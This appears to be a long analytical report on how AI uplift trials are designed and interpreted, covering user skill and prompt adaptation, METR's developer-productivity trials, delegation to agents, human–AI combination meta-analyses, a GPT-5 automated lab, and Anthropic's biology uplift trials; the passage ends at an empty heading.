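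Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 handled poor prompts much better than those of mid-2025. They also say that the newer models no longer make several consequential mistakes that the older ones made. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems reasonable. If newer models get more out of poor prompts, the least skilled users may gain the most.

Researchers can study this cheaply by replaying old prompts, which means sending the messages that participants wrote for one model to another and comparing the answers. But replay can't show what those participants would have written to the new model. In a conversation, it may fail after the first reply. If the old model gave an answer and the new one asks a question, the participant's saved second message won't make sense. Replay therefore works best when no prompt depends on an earlier reply.

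### How people adapt to a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that fits this condition. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture with an AI image generator. Each person had at least ten tries, and the best performers earned a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting their prompts. Participants didn't know which system they had, and the generators retained nothing from earlier prompts.

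A program scored how closely each image resembled the target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer and more likely to build on their earlier attempts. The experiment had no group without AI, which isn't needed to compare two systems.

To find out how much of the gain came from the new prompts, the researchers replayed everyone's prompts on both generators. Write Q(model, prompts) for the average score of a combination. The total gain then splits into two parts:

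Total gain = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The first bracket, 0.0084 or 51 per cent of the total, is what people would gain if the model changed and they kept writing prompts as before. The second, 0.0079, is what they gained by adapting their prompts, and it made up almost all the rest. An evaluator who tested DALL-E 3 only with prompts written for DALL-E 2 would therefore have missed about half the improvement.

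"About half" is a rough figure. The p-value for the effect of adapting was 0.024, which implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The split also depends on which change one counts first. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 improved DALL-E 2's images by only 0.0020, which could have been chance, so someone who counted the change in prompts first would credit it with about an eighth of the gain. The longer descriptions were valuable mainly because the new model could follow them, so the gain came from the combination of prompts and model.

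Having GPT-4 secretly rewrite people's prompts cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58 per cent. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target picture or slightly changed what the person meant. The rewriter was part of the AI system's architecture in the broad sense, and it hindered people who had worked out what to ask for. It might have helped someone who wanted an attractive picture and didn't much mind what was in it.

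These participants adapted in a single session of under half an hour, with no training. That is encouraging for comparisons of successive versions of a product, since users might need only a little practice to catch up with a new version. But these participants could see at once how close their picture was to the target and try again in seconds, while a novice in a laboratory might wait days to learn that the AI's advice was wrong. DALL-E 3 also worked much like DALL-E 2 from a user's point of view, and a less familiar system could take far longer to learn.

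#### A model in which better systems narrow the gap

Jahani and colleagues also propose a simple formula for how skill and model quality combine. The quality of someone's result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort she puts into her prompts. Each unit of effort costs her k, and she chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. She stops when one more unit of effort would add exactly k to the quality, which happens when e^(−θsx) = k/(θs). Her best result is therefore Q = 1 − k/(θs).

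Suppose k is 0.05, one user has a skill of 0.4 and another has 0.8. Their results are 0.50 and 0.75 with a model of capacity 0.25, and 0.75 and 0.875 with a model of capacity 0.5. The better model helps both users, but it helps the less skilled one more, so the gap between them halves.

The experiment partly supports this. People who performed worse gained more from the move to DALL-E 3, though the researchers found no clear difference in how much people of different abilities gained from adapting their prompts. The formula also uses one number for a user's skill with every model. Under that assumption, a model with higher capacity is better for everyone, so the ranking of two systems never depends on who uses them. But the ranking can change with the users if the two systems take different skills to learn.

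### When the better system depends on the user

In an invented example, 10 per cent of people finish a task without AI. System A is powerful but awkward to use, and 20 per cent of untrained users and 60 per cent of trained users finish with it. System B prompts users for details they forgot to mention, so training makes less difference. With B, 30 per cent of untrained users and 45 per cent of trained users finish.

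| | Untrained users | Trained users |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 10% | 10% |
| Success with A | 20% | 60% |
| Success with B | 30% | 45% |
| Uplift from A | 10 points | 50 points |
| Uplift from B | 20 points | 35 points |

B gives untrained users twice as much uplift as A, but A gives trained users 15 points more than B. The ranking would still depend on training if uplift were reported as a ratio. For untrained users, A multiplies success by 2 and B by 3, while for trained users, A multiplies it by 6 and B by 4.5.

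A study that mixes trained and untrained participants gives a weighted average of their success rates. If t is the share of participants with training, the average is 20 + 40t per cent with A and 30 + 15t per cent with B. The two are equal when t is 0.4, where both systems have an uplift of 26 percentage points. B appears better when the trained share is smaller than this, and A when it is larger.

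Suppose one laboratory recruits a group in which 20 per cent have training, and another recruits a group in which 70 per cent do. The first finds uplifts of 18 points for A and 23 for B, and the second finds 38 for A and 30.5 for B, though neither has made a mistake. If the two groups were instead the same country's population a few years apart, the uplift from A would have more than doubled without any change to the system.

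The example also shows why equal uplift may not mean the same thing for different systems. In the group where both systems score 26 points, a company that trained everyone would do much better with A. A is also the greater misuse concern, because a determined attacker can practise.

None of the studies here found a reversal this large. The image experiment found some evidence that weaker performers gained more from the newer model, but it compared successive products from the same company. Reversals seem more likely between systems that require different habits, such as a chatbot and an agent that works best with a detailed specification at the start. To find one, researchers would have to test both systems with both kinds of user.

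### What researchers can do about skill

#### Train the participants

Training every participant is the most direct remedy, and it would keep researchers from concluding that a system is useless when participants just don't know how to use it. The laboratory trial and OpenAI's earlier biology trial both trained their participants. But four hours of general instruction didn't make everyone in the laboratory trial an expert user, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies could train people more intensively and more often.

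Giving participants the same number of training hours on each system favours whichever system resembles what people already use. A course in good prompting also draws on years of other people's experience with chatbots, whereas the instructors for a new kind of system might be nearly as inexperienced as the participants.

A better rule would be to let people practise until they stop improving, and to report how long that took. Researchers could then compare the systems at their best and still show that one takes an afternoon to learn and the other a month. The practice problems should differ from the test problems, or the study would measure how well people remember the answers.

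Researchers could also randomise the training itself, because a trial in which everyone gets the same course can't show how much the course mattered. With a system like A, where training raises success from 20 to 60 per cent, about 25 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the training's effect. Most real effects will be smaller, so detecting them will take far more people.

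#### Report results separately by skill

Researchers could measure participants' skill and report a separate result for each level, instead of training everyone to the same level. This would have exposed the reversal between A and B. Skill has to be measured before randomisation, because grouping people by how well they used the AI during the study would mix the causes of success with its effects.

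Studies more often define their participants by skill at the task. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people took on cybersecurity challenges. The trial concerned attackers below expert level, so the relevant skill was knowledge of cybersecurity, which is different from skill with AI. An expert programmer may never have learned to use an agent, and a teenager who knows little about networks may have been using one for a year.

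Hong and colleagues asked about previous experience with language models. For growing cells, they found no clear sign that experience changed how much people gained from access to the models (p = 0.12). But dividing 153 people by experience leaves small groups, so only a large difference would have shown up reliably. Self-reported experience is also a crude measure of skill, since people can use a chatbot every day and still use it badly.

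Comparing different kinds of system makes the measurement harder. A prompting test built around chatbots might sort people well for a study of another chatbot but almost at random for a study of a different kind of system. Researchers would then call both groups "highly skilled" although only one was skilled with the system it used. They could give each group a short test on its own system, but they would need some reason to think that high scores on the two tests showed equal skill.

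#### Test the system without a user

When a model can answer a study's questions alone, a standalone arm is easy to add because it needs no more participants. In the computer study, this arm showed that novices using the models scored about half of what the models scored alone on the molecular biology test. Without it, a reader might have taken the novices' 25 per cent to be the limit of the models' ability. The size of the gap also suggests whether to expect more uplift as people get better at using the models.

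People working with the model can exceed its standalone score, because they can add knowledge it lacks or notice when it has answered the wrong question. The standalone score also depends on human skill, since somebody has to write the model's instructions and choose its tools. An experienced evaluator will probably do this well for a familiar chatbot, but the first people to test a new kind of system might do it badly and conclude that the system is weak.

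A standalone arm may be impossible for laboratory work, because a chatbot can't grow cells without a person or a robot to do the handling. Researchers can test the model alone on the written parts, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA, which would help to show whether errors in those parts came from the model or the user. This test wouldn't measure how well a beginner would carry out the advice.

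#### Count ordinary skill as part of the result

One could also reply that the result needs no correction for skill, because people use AI with whatever skill they have, and a system that only experts can operate does give most people less help. A government that wants to know what the public could do with a system next month should recruit people like the public and let them use it as they normally would, since a month of training would make them more skilled than the people they represent.

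This is a good reply for decisions about the near future, but it weakens over longer periods because people learn from each other as well as from their own practice. Once one person discovers a good way of using a system, thousands can copy it. Hong and colleagues expect novices' ability to get help from AI to change as people become more familiar with it, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Active Site wants to repeat such trials regularly to track both the models' abilities and the users' skills. If both change between two trials, though, the results alone won't show which was responsible. To separate the two effects, some of the new participants would have to use the old system, if its developer still offers it.

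Ordinary skill is also a poor standard for comparing designs, because it favours whatever people have used most. A new system might do worse than a chatbot this year and better next year only because people had learned to use it. For a safety decision, the most useful trial would probably include one group with ordinary skill and another that had practised until it stopped improving. The people most likely to misuse a system may not be typical users, and they could practise for more than four hours.

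## How new kinds of AI system change the way people work with them

Long practice with a chatbot may not prepare someone for a system that takes over a different part of the job. Programming is the best place to see this, because programmers have gone from code completion to chat to agents in a few years, and researchers have run trials during that time.

Code completion is fairly easy to study. The programmer is working the whole time, so researchers can measure her work by the time it takes and create a control arm by switching the feature off. With chat, researchers also have to count the time she spends writing requests and reading answers, and she still has to copy the useful parts into her program and run it herself. With an agent, she describes the task, and the AI finds the right files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if it fails. She may have nothing to do for ten minutes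 or several hours.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from before agents were common. Ninety-six Google engineers worked on a complex programming task, and access to three AI features cut the time it took by about 21 per cent, though the confidence interval was wide. The features were Google's own, from the summer of 2024, and Paradis and colleagues warn that the effect may not carry over to other tools or later years.

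### METR's first trial

Artificial tasks can make AI look better than it is. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) give the example of an earlier experiment in which programmers wrote a very basic web server. The model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. They also distrust studies that count lines of code, because AI can make a program longer without making it do more.

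A trial at METR used real work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help write). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the tasks took them about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, so each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without. Developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI could not influence what counted as a task.

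When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The endpoint was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, which shows that asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for a trial.

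In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, checking the AI's output, waiting and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects was one reason for the slowdown, since the AI lacked that knowledge and the developers were already fast. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which is some evidence that lack of practice did not cause the slowdown.

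The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects using models that newer ones have since replaced. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR again chose at random which tasks developers could do with AI, but cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

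For the returning developers, AI changed completion time by an estimated −18 per cent (confidence interval −38 to +9). For the new ones, the estimate was −4 per cent (−15 to +9). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the true effect was larger than these estimates, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing from the data.

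More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has equal numbers of two kinds of task, both of which take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to one kind and cuts the other to 15 minutes, so it saves 37.5 per cent of her time overall. If she leaves half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 25 per cent. If she leaves out all of them, it will measure none. Random assignment still works in each case, but it can only compare the tasks she submits.

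In the uplift formula, the task and its time limit, T, stay fixed unless the experimenter changes them. But METR let developers choose their own tasks to make the trial realistic, so better AI could change T by changing which tasks developers were willing to submit. Better AI also changed the participants, P.

Some problems arose after tasks had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers mostly abandon the long tasks, the remaining ones will make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also said that the finished code differed in quality between the two conditions, or that they now took on different kinds of work to suit the agents. Completion times don't measure either difference.

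METR thinks developers and tasks were missing mainly because expectations of AI had risen, but acknowledges that the pay cut probably contributed. The two changes happened together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The problem seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to allow for the missing data and estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent. This isn't a best guess, because the reanalysis deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect.

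In a progress report, METR called the trial's method "now unreliable". The organisation has proposed several changes, most of which have obvious drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while, but they would provide less evidence about long projects. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the tasks would be less realistic than work they had chosen themselves. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none would also reduce selective choice of tasks, but METR expects that even more people would then refuse to join, and such a trial needs more participants to detect the same effect.

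A control arm without AI is still possible in other settings. Hong and colleagues kept 76 novices in one for up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices had fixed tasks and didn't have to give up their usual way of doing their own jobs. Recruitment is probably hardest for studies of skilled people who already use AI every day, a group companies particularly want to know about.

### What counts as working time

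Some of METR's developers had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes giving instructions, the agent works for 40, and she spends 10 minutes checking the result. Her own time on the task falls by 70 per cent, to 15 minutes, but the time from start to finish rises by 10 per cent, to 55 minutes.

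Suppose she starts three such tasks one after another and checks each when it is ready. She finishes all three in 75 minutes, compared with 150 by hand, which halves the time per task from 50 minutes to 25. All three figures are correct, but an employer paying for her day would care most about the time per task, while someone waiting for an urgent repair would care about the 55 minutes.

Working on several tasks at once can bias a trial that randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI. If a participant does one task by hand while an agent works on another, the agent may interrupt her with questions. The interruptions make the task without AI take longer, so the trial exaggerates how much time the agent saves.

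In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) measured both attention and total time. They compared GitHub Copilot, which they studied as a completion and chat tool, with the agent OpenHands. Twenty students spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on two tasks of the same type. All of them used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while participants using Copilot's chat could choose among several models that Chen and colleagues considered similarly good.

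Participants succeeded 25 per cent of the time with Copilot and 60 per cent with the agent (p = 0.02). Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, or 27.9 including the agent's running time. The agent therefore halved participants' effort without making the work faster. In ordinary work, people could have done something else while the agent ran.

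Judging by the percentages, only about 5 people succeeded with Copilot and 12 with the agent, so the average times are rough. The averages also cover different problems, since nobody solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot.

With both tools, people usually began by pasting in the task description. Copilot users then had to install software and run the program themselves, and one spent about 8 minutes getting the software to work. The agent did most of this without help. Although the participants had never used an agent, they did better with it, perhaps because it left less for them to get wrong. However, 55 per cent said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. If people had to explain or repair their program a week later without AI, the agent's advantage might be smaller or disappear.

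Chen and colleagues didn't include an arm without AI in their experiment, so they didn't have to recruit people to work without it, but they can't say how much either tool helps compared with having no AI.

### When users hand over the whole task

Suppose everyone in the AI arm pastes in the task and submits whatever the system returns. The arm's success rate is then the system's standalone score, s. If the control arm succeeds at a rate c, then

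Uplift = s − c

In practice, some people will hand over everything and others will work alongside the system. If a share d of users delegate the whole task, and the rest succeed at a rate m, then

Uplift = d × s + (1 − d) × m − c

For example, let s be 60 per cent, m 40 per cent and c 10 per cent. The uplift is 34 percentage points if a fifth of users delegate, and 48 points if nine-tenths do, which is close to the limit of 50.

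Most people will at least look at the work before they submit it. Let k be the chance that a user leaves correct work alone, and r the chance that she repairs incorrect work. Then

Success with AI = s × k + (1 − s) × r

Users who delegate completely keep every correct answer and repair no wrong ones, so k is 1 and r is 0. If k is instead 0.95 and r is 0.3, users spoil one correct answer in twenty and repair three wrong ones in ten. With a system that is right 60 per cent of the time, this checking raises the success rate to 69 per cent. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, it lowers the success rate to about 92 per cent, because there are fewer mistakes to repair and more correct answers to spoil. At these values of k and r, checking lowers the success rate whenever the system is right more than about 86 per cent of the time.

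The example assumes that k and r stay the same as the system improves, but they might not. A better system's remaining mistakes could be harder to spot, which would lower r, or users could learn to leave its work alone, which would raise k.

If people delegated tasks fully to AI systems, researchers could compare some systems without recruiting anyone to use them. For two systems with the same control arm, the difference in uplift would equal the difference between their standalone scores. METR already plans to keep testing agents on their own as one source of evidence about productivity. But this method works only if people really do delegate, and in the computer-based biology study, novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone.

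#### What still matters

The interface should matter less when the user types one request and collects one result. Skill matters less too, but the user still has to say what she wants. In most experiments, participants can paste in a clear description of the task written by the researchers. At work, a manager may know only that customers are complaining about the website. These experiments could therefore make delegation look easier than it is.

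Tools and permissions matter more. A model will finish more tasks when it can run a program and read the error message than when it can only write code. An agent that has to ask before every command may sit idle overnight if nobody answers. Researchers who report a standalone score should therefore say what the agent could use, what it could do without asking, and how long it ran.

People may also add something that the standalone score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues started from problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation, yet students working with it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they corrected the agent when it went wrong. This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues changed some of the problems and an agent that fails once may succeed on a second try. Choosing such problems also leaves out the tasks where complete delegation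 would have worked best.

### When people do worse than the AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

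An uplift study normally compares people who use the AI with people who don't, but not with the AI working alone. It can therefore find a large benefit even when the AI would have done the task better by itself.

Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI. In those experiments, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, people with AI did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which people did two tasks with advice from an AI that was equally accurate on both. The last two columns below give the measured uplift and what it would have been if people had accepted every answer from the AI.

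| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift | Uplift if people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | 18 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | −8 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people looking at birds apparently knew when to ignore the AI, while the people reading hotel reviews sometimes overruled it when it was right. In the terms used above, the people looking at birds had a high k and a high r.

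More than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person. Only three experiments divided a task in advance, giving some parts to the AI and others to the person. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about agents, which can complete whole parts of a job before anyone looks at the work.

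*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and argues that most of the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants were told afterwards whether they had been right. This makes sense, since people can hardly learn when to trust a system if they don't know when it was wrong. But the reanalysis compares different studies, so an experiment that randomised the feedback would be better evidence.

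People working with newer AI still seem to do worse than the better of the two working alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which the earlier analysis had not clearly found. The comparison isn't randomised, and the human checks on the automated analysis were small.

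### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, came close to delegating one part of a project entirely to AI. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments. They aimed to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using a method that needs no living cells.

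People chose the problem, the objective and the limits on what the system could try. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 interpreted the results and designed the next round. A program checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Staff prepared and loaded the materials and improved the procedure when the early results varied too much.

After six rounds and 29,527 different mixtures, the best one made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40 per cent less than the previous best published figure of $698. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the count at more than 36,000 mixtures, and says that the work still needed human oversight and covered only one protein.

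The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. Before that round, the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing the existing record. They also improved some of the materials. Nobody can say how much each change contributed. If most of the improvement came from the tools rather than the model, another model with the same tools might have done as well.

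Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Michael Jewett, whose group held the record, found the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had suggested one of the main cost-saving ideas used by Jewett's group before it saw their paper. GPT-5 therefore probably did more than search through other people's results, but it is unclear how much more.

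The 40 per cent comes from a comparison with a published record, not a control arm, so it isn't an uplift in the sense of a human uplift study. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* reports that Jewett's group tested 1,231 mixtures, which it chose with a statistical method for screening many ingredients at once. GPT-5 had about 24 times as many attempts and could also build on the group's results.

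A fairer test would give several teams of scientists the same robots, materials, papers and number of experiments, but let only some teams use GPT-5. This would measure how much GPT-5 adds to an automated laboratory. If the teams without GPT-5 also had no robots, the test would measure how much the whole automated system adds to ordinary laboratory work. The second effect might be much larger, and a government worried about misuse would need to know whether the people it was worried about could get access to an automated laboratory.

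The project took six months, so either trial would be extremely expensive even with only ten teams in each arm, and a trial of that size could detect only a large effect. As AI takes on longer projects, researchers may have to choose between realistic tasks and enough participants for informative results.

### Design tools that don't use language

Other kinds of AI besides GPT-5 can choose experiments. *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025) applies active learning to the same kind of problem. In active learning, a program picks the next experiments by how much it expects to learn from them. The user tells the program what to vary and measure, rather than conversing with it, and already leaves the choice of experiments entirely to it. The program proposes a set of experiments, receives the results and proposes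 more.

Other tools propose the protein design itself. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a review of tools for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, describes automated laboratories that could test such designs in daily or weekly cycles. As these cycles get faster, people have less time to consider each result and will probably leave more decisions to the software.

Uplift studies of these design tools seem to be rare at best, and none turned up to compare with the trials of chatbots and agents. The absence of language alone doesn't explain this gap, because the breast-screening programs and much of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis, such as the program that identified birds, don't use language either. But a person can accept or reject those programs' answers immediately, while a design tool returns something that somebody has to make and test, and only a few specialists may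 be able to use it.

Researchers could still run a trial. They could give specialists a fixed number of experiments, let half the specialists use the new tool and the rest use the statistical methods they already know, then compare the two groups' best designs.

Language models also make it harder to study such tools separately. Khalil and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write the code for the part of their system that designs experiments, and they didn't revise it by hand. A participant in a chatbot study could get similar code if she knew to ask for it, and a capable agent might write it without being asked. The uplift researchers attributed to the language model would then include help from a quite different kind of AI.

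## What a result for one system says about the next

By the time researchers publish an uplift trial, many people have moved to a newer system, and readers want to know what the old result implies about the new one. Two of the four claims of independence are relevant to this question. Claim 3 is that equal scores mean the same thing for different systems, and claim 4 is that a result for one system holds for the next.

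### What changes between studies

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and heard about several ways a result can go out of date. The AI system can change during the study, and so can the participants. One interviewee thought that a complete novice would get little from AI at first but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about it.

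The control arm also changes, because companies keep adding AI to ordinary tools. Suppose 10 per cent of people finish a task without the AI system and 30 per cent with it. A year later the figures are 25 and 45 per cent, and the year after that they are 40 and 60. The uplift is 20 points every year, even though the share of people who finish with AI has doubled. One interviewee compared this to boiling a frog. Researchers can guard against it by also comparing each year's AI arm with the first year's control arm, which in this example would show a rise from 20 points to 50.

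Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems into nine kinds and rated how specific each is to language models. Only intervention fidelity, which requires that participants receive the system the study meant to test, got the highest rating, "LLM-native", for problems with little or no precedent in other trials. Control arms that change and differences in participants' skill got the middle rating, for problems that other trials have had but whose usual remedies don't work well enough here. Interpreting results across models and over time got the lowest, for familiar problems that language models make worse. The researchers describe these ratings as their own judgement.

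"LLM-native" seems slightly wrong as a description of the intervention fidelity problem, which comes mostly from how companies deliver AI. A chatbot can change in the middle of a trial because it runs on its developer's computers, and the owner of an online protein-design tool could also update it without telling anyone. But researchers who download an open model can keep it the same for years. A new network design would therefore not create or remove the problem. A system that kept learning from its users would be an exception, since it would change even if nobody updated it.

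An uplift study can't easily be repeated for every new system. As one interviewee put it, it is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". A new trial may also take longer than the gap between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's report on the new model, is dated 24 July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, 39 days later. Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so a trial of that length that began on 24 July would still have been running on 1 September.

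### Reweighting an old result

Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now with how well they would do after a few more years of practice. Researchers can sometimes estimate the later figure from an old trial. Suppose access to a system raises beginners' chance of finishing a task by 5 points and practised users' chance by 25. A study in which 80 per cent of participants are beginners will find an average uplift of

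0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points.

If half the population has since become practised, researchers can keep the two group results and change the weights:

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15 points.

This calculation is called reweighting. It requires that participants' experience was recorded before the study began, and that the study included enough people at each level of experience. It also assumes that practised users outside the study gain as much as those in it. That could easily be false if the study's practised users were enthusiasts who taught themselves, while most later ones learned only because an employer made them.

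Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With the median study's 110 participants, each arm would have 44 beginners and 11 practised users. If 10 per cent of each group finish without AI, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original 9-point estimate extends about 13 points either way. The interval for the reweighted 15-point estimate extends about 18 points either way, because half of that estimate depends on the 22 practised users.

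None of this helps with a new system. Suppose it adds 20 points for beginners and 28 for practised users, so its true uplift in the half-and-half population is 24 points. Someone with only the old data will still calculate 15 points. The old data can't reveal the mistake because all of it describes people using the old system, and a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

In this example, testing the new system matters more than having an up-to-date mix of participants. A trial of the new system with the old mix would give 21.6 points, which is only 2.4 points too low, while the reweighted result for the old system is 9 points too low. The mix of participants would matter more if the new system took longer to learn.

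### Anthropic's biology trials

If results carry over at all, they probably do so between successive models from one company that runs its own trials, but few companies have published enough to check. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

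Anthropic says it wanted tests that "involve real people" and compare AI with the most accessible alternative, the internet. In its early trials, people spent up to two days planning how a hypothetical attacker might acquire a biological weapon. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025, each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times, and says every participant made critical errors.

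It is hard to tell how much of this is chance. Anthropic attaches a margin of 11 to 13 points to each average. Sonnet 4's lead over the control group is probably real if these margins are standard deviations, but it could easily be luck if they are standard errors.

Anthropic's thresholds show how much an uplift ratio depends on the control group's score. The company judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. But the control group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it close enough to that threshold to release the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

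Even comparisons within this series need care. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one, so the measured uplift of 1.70 times may be too low for the final model. Deloitte had also updated its marking scheme since the previous round, which tested Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under the updated scheme, that model's uplift was 1.53 times. Using one scheme for both rounds makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for differences between the two groups of participants.

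#### A different trial for Opus 4.5

Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a trial for Claude Opus 4.5 that was different in almost every way. It addressed a higher risk threshold, which concerns help to experts and state programmes.

| | Planning trial | Virology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Latest models tested | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Write a protocol for a difficult piece of virology |
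| Participants | Novices | Experts at doctoral level |
| Time limit | Two days | Four days |
| Average without AI | 25% | At least 33% (calculated below) |
| Average with AI | 42% with Sonnet 4, 63% with Opus 4 | 67% with Opus 4.5 |
| Anthropic's signal of concern | 5 times the control group's score | More than twice the control group's score, or fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 |

The scores of 63 and 67 per cent don't show that Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Opus 4, because they come from different people doing different work. Experts had also attempted the virology task with the older models, and averaged 50 per cent with Opus 4 and 40 per cent with Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic warns that the Opus 4 groups had a different time limit, so even these figures aren't fully comparable with the Opus 4.5 score. The Opus 4.5 group and its control group both had four days, so the trial is still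 a fair test of Opus 4.5 against no AI, but some of the model's lead over Opus 4 may come from the time limit.

Opus 4 outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on both tasks, so the ranking was the same for novices and experts, but the size of the lead differed. In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift was 65 per cent higher than Sonnet 3.7's (2.53 divided by 1.53). In the virology trial, its score was 24 per cent higher, and its uplift would also be 24 per cent higher if the two models' control groups had performed equally well.

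#### The 2026 models

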